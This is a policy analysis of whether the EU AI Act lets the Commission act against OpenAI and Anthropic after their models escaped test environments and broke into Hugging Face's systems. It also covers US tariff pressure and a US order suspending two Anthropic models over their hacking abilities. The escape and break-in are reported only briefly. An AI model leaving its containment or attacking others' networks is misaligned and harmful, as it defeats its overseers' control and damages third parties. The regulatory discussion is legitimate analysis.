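Commissioner Virkkunen gave the broadest reason, telling Reuters that the Act covers the entire life cycle of AI models. Article 55 and the guidelines give that reading some support, as they do in the dispute over testing before release. But the Act's definition of these models leaves out those still in research, so a court that starts with the definition may never consider the life-cycle argument.

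A Commission official gave Euronews a narrower answer, which Punto Informatico quotes in Italian. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened" with Hugging Face. This makes intuitive sense, because the exemption protects research inside a laboratory, and a company whose model breaks into somebody else's network can hardly call the matter purely internal.

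Yet the official's answer is hard to find in the law. The exemption ends when a company places a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. It would also be odd if a company had no duty under the Act to prevent an escape but came under the Act once it had failed to prevent one. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's position, because a law that covers a model's whole life would also cover the test.

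Bloomberg's sources offered the most promising answer. They accepted that the Act exempts research, but said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission would ask whether the company had properly considered beforehand that a model with strong hacking skills might leave the test environment, and whether its precautions matched that risk. It wouldn't punish the company for the model's break-in at Hugging Face itself.

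This argument is strong for a model already on sale. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, so a company can't easily claim that the law is irrelevant to how it runs those tests. The break-ins also involved two of the large-scale risks on the European Commission's list, loss of control and cyber offence.

The argument is weaker for an unreleased model, but it could still succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic both had other advanced models on the European market and presumably used much of the same security for all of them. A break-out by an unreleased model could therefore reveal a weakness in the security of the models the company was selling. The Commission would need the companies' internal documents to prove that connection.

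Both companies have also signed the safety code, which includes rules on closed test environments. Punto Informatico takes their signatures as a commitment to meet the Act's duties. The signatures help the Commission show what a careful company should have done, but they don't resolve the experts' objection, because a voluntary code can't widen what the law covers.

### What the Commission would still have to prove

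Even if the Act applies, a break-in doesn't automatically mean a company violated it. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and a company can do that conscientiously and still have an accident. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company was at least negligent.

If OpenAI argued that the breach was "unprecedented" and that nobody could have planned for it, the defence would look weak, because signatories to the safety code had already been asked a year earlier to write scenarios for loss of control. The UN panel's view that basic cybersecurity practices were missing would also count against OpenAI, although the panel was not applying EU law and the Commission would need its own evidence.

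The dates give both companies another possible defence. When the break-ins happened, the duties for newer models already applied but the article on fines did not. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission could reply that the conduct was already illegal, but this would be a new question for a court. The Commission would be safer relying on a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a company leaving its risk assessment uncorrected once it knew about the break-ins.

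The Commission can avoid most of the experts' argument, and all of the dispute about earlier fines, by limiting a first case to models that were on sale in the EU and to what the companies did about those models' risks from August onwards. Such a case would leave unreleased models for later. It would also barely cover the July break-ins, which may disappoint people who expect the Commission to punish them.

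If the Commission instead brings a case over an unreleased model, it will probably have to defend its reading of the exemption before the EU courts in Luxembourg. If it lost, companies could keep their most capable models in testing for as long as they liked without answering to the AI Office. Lawmakers could close that gap by amending the definition, but they only finished their last amendments to the Act in July.

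## Pressure on enforcement from Washington, industry and civil society

The Commission might hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic even if it had a sound case. Most makers of advanced models are American, and European businesses and governments rely on their models and cloud services. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States on the EU's behalf.

Trade worries have delayed a large EU fine before. In September 2025, the EU reportedly held off on penalising Google for breaking competition law, then fined it $3.5 billion later the same week, according to The Hill. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had vocally supported the delay, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

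### The Google fine and the tariff threats

On 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office gained its powers over model makers, the Commission fined Google again, this time €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026) reports that €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its Play store.

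President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe. He announced an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows Washington to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers discriminatory. Earlier that week, 25 US lawmakers had asked him for such an investigation. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (USTR, 2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reported that the Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy".

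The fine had nothing to do with the AI Act, and most of the American threats have concerned the DMA, the Digital Services Act or national taxes on digital services. But Google also makes advanced AI models, and the AI Act allows much larger fines than the one that angered Trump. Three percent of the worldwide turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about ten times the July fine.

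Washington has both threatened and imposed tariffs since late 2025, often for unrelated reasons:

| When | American threat or measure | Tied to EU digital rules? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | No relief on steel and aluminium without digital concessions | Yes |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees or restrictions on European service companies | Yes |
| June 2026 | Threat of 100 percent tariffs on EU countries planning digital services taxes | Yes, but to taxes |
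| July 2026 | Duties of at least 10 percent on about 60 trading partners | No, to forced labour |
| July 2026 | Trump's announcement of an investigation into EU tech fines | Yes |
| October 2026 | Renewed warning on steel and other goods | Yes, to DMA enforcement |
| November 2026 | Proposed 15 percent tariff on EU goods | No, to factory overcapacity |

The November proposal came out of an eight-month investigation into 16 economies (Stan, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, 2026). That investigation had started well before July, so the proposal was not revenge for the Google fine. It was open for comment until 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). An investigation into the tech fines would take months, and Trump has carried out some tariff threats and retreated from others (TTNews, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after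 Google fine*).

Steel is the area where Washington's pressure has cost Europe money. The US already imposes high tariffs on European steel, so it can keep up the pressure by leaving them in place. Agence Europe's *Washington ties any opening on steel and aluminium trade to EU concessions* described the US demand for concessions in November 2025. Eleven months later, the Commission told EU governments that the Trump administration had repeated the demand, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

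The December threat came after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The Trade Representative's office named European companies that might face retaliation, and Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists the French developer Mistral among them. Enforcing EU rules against American AI companies could therefore hurt one of the few European companies that compete with them.

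### Has the pressure worked?

Pressure from Washington has not stopped the Commission from fining US tech companies. Trump ordered US agencies to scrutinise the EU's digital laws in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. Two months later, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. It later fined Google, then X, then Google again.

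Pressure may have made the fines smaller. The July fine on Google was less than 3 percent of the maximum under the DMA, which is 10 percent of turnover, or more than €30 billion for Alphabet. But maximum fines are meant for the worst breaches, so a low fine doesn't prove that the Commission was afraid. No one can count the cases that officials decided not to open, but a group of European entrepreneurs and investors thought officials had opened too few. The day before the Google fine, the group wrote in *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026) that the promise to enforce the law was "still largely unkept".

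Brussels has also agreed to discuss its digital cases against American companies with Washington. In June 2026, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen would lead the talks (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). Critics told Euronews that the talks gave Washington a privileged way to lobby against EU rules. Virkkunen is also responsible for the AI Office, so she hears American complaints about the digital cases while supervising officials who are preparing a separate set of cases.

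If the dialogue fails, some in Washington want a trade case against the DMA. ITIF, a think tank that regards the EU as intransigent, lays out the grounds for one in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). But trade threats don't always work, even on a government with less economic weight than the EU. Brazil kept its digital competition bill after the United States opened a Section 301 investigation, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*.

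### The order that switched off two models

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Bertuzzi reported that American security agencies had found that Mythos could identify exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. Anthropic complied, and European users lost access too.

The Commission spent the following weekend working out what this meant for Europeans. It warned that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. The department had lifted the controls by 7 July, so the interruption lasted at most about a month.

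The order showed how little say Europe has over technology it depends on, although it was not a punishment for EU regulation. A single American department could take away a product that European companies were using, and the EU had no legal means of keeping it available. Virkkunen used the episode to call for quick adoption of a package that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The package still needed the agreement of Parliament and the member governments. The EU estimates that foreign companies provide over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. This figure covers far more than AI, but it suggests that reducing the dependence would take a long time.

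The AI Office's harshest sanction is to have a model withdrawn from the market, which would affect European customers much as the American order did. Officials will probably reserve it for emergencies and prefer fines or binding commitments. But if Brussels ever did withdraw a model because of its hacking abilities, Washington would find it harder to object in principle, having just done the same.

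### The case for acting early

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories asked both officials to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases, Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". She suggested starting with cyber risks, but didn't want the Office to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident had happened.

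By that measure, the Office had made a reasonable start by early December. It had sent its first formal questions within about three weeks and was assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027, so even formal proceedings in January would fall within that period.

A second letter, in November, went further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with every available step, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market.

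National leaders can't order the Commission to fine anyone, because the treaties require it to act independently of governments. But they can make fines easier to impose by paying for more staff and supporting the Commission when Washington threatens tariffs. A commissioner who expects the German or Italian government to complain about car exports the day after a fine has a reason to delay it.

The letter's second demand is that the EU be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. A developer that understates its training computation could stay below the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and officials couldn't tell by using the model. The law already lets the Office demand records and test models, but the Office lacks enough people and equipment to do so routinely. The European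 evaluation centre that might help isn't due until 2027.

The signatories also argued that strict enforcement would benefit European companies. That is plausible for businesses that build on American models and want to know how safe those models are. It's less obvious for Mistral, which has to follow the same rules and might also suffer from American retaliation.

### The case for restraint

European as well as American companies worry about cost, unclear rules and the risk that Europeans will get new products late. In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act, warning that "unclear, overlapping" rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

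The complaints about unclear rules had some merit. The Commission published some of its guidance only days before the duties it explained took effect, and it is still disputed whether the Act covers models in testing. Lawmakers later delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for general-purpose models. A company accused of breaking a rule that nobody had explained can fairly expect a warning first. The Commission therefore has reason to begin with questions and keep early fines low, but unclear rules don't excuse a company that leaves a known security problem unfixed.

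Cost is a weaker argument for the companies that matter most here, because any company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk can also afford to pay people to assess it. Smaller firms have more reason to worry about cost, especially if several laws apply to the same product.

Meta and Apple have both released AI products later in the EU than in the US. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch, and Apple's AI features reached iPhones roughly five months late. But Meta had been in a dispute over privacy law and Apple blamed the DMA, so neither delay shows what enforcing the AI Act would do. Both companies also had an interest in making European customers impatient with European rules.

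The Commission prefers to talk with companies first. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with them, and the Office has said that its informal compliance talks may intensify after August, according to Wilson Sonsini. The law firm added that the EU's privacy regulators and its Agency for Fundamental Rights had called for strong enforcement. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was expected to begin with priority issues common to all providers, such as safety and security, which is consistent with its August requests.

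### What earlier cases suggest

The Commission has only a short record of enforcing its recent digital laws, but it offers some evidence for both sides:

| Case | Opened | Decided | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite (Digital Services Act) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 3½ months | Binding commitments |
| Apple and Meta (DMA) | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months | Fines of €500 million and €200 million |
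| X (Digital Services Act) | December 2023 | December 2025 | Almost 2 years | Fine of €120 million |
| Google (DMA) | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | Fine of €890 million |

The case against X was the Commission's first under the Digital Services Act. The 2025 decision covered only the "deceptive design" of X's paid blue checkmark, gaps in its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. Questions about illegal content remained open, and in January 2026 the Commission opened another case over Grok.

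The Commission took seven months to gather evidence and send X its preliminary findings, then almost seventeen more to decide on a fine. Political caution may explain some of the second wait, but companies also need time to defend themselves, and the Commission needs time to draft a decision that will survive in court. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would finish around the end of 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times.

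TikTok's case went much faster. The company had launched an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission feared the app would be addictive, particularly for children. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards within days. TikTok paused them almost at once and later promised never to bring them back in the EU.

Supporters of dialogue can fairly cite this case, because it ended without a fine. But TikTok gave way when the Commission was about to use its powers, and the letter writers want the AI Office to be ready to do the same. TikTok also gave up just one feature of a minor app. OpenAI or Anthropic would resist more strongly if the Commission demanded changes to how they test their main products.

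The July break-ins support the same conclusion, since the Office made formal requests after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Talks are a sensible way to start, provided companies believe that poor answers will have consequences.

### Looking for allies abroad

The EU would be less exposed to American pressure if other countries had similar rules. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy, Brussels hoped that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing an agreement through the G7 and G20 groups of large economies and the United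 Nations, arguing that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and will probably happen again.

The elections changed less than officials in Brussels might hope. Trump still runs trade and foreign policy, and he can veto laws and use Section 301 without a new vote in Congress. Any G20 agreement would also need China's support, and UN talks are usually slow. The signatories of the November letter suggested a narrower project, an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

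The EU and US may be closer on substance than their leaders' statements suggest. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, found that they were gradually converging on AI governance while trust between them collapsed, largely because of Trump's attempt to annex Greenland early in the year. Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026) reported that Virkkunen also played down the gap in September, pointing to the role of American courts in policing technology companies.

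In September 2026, AI companies also made voluntary commitments in the United States, which they have little reason to fight because they chose to accept them. But a company that breaks them risks mainly embarrassment and the president's anger. In the EU, the Commission can fine the same company for refusing to answer questions or open its model for testing, whether or not it signed anything. The American government can also compel companies, as it did with Anthropic in June, but EU law differs by setting out in advance what companies must do and how they can defend themselves.
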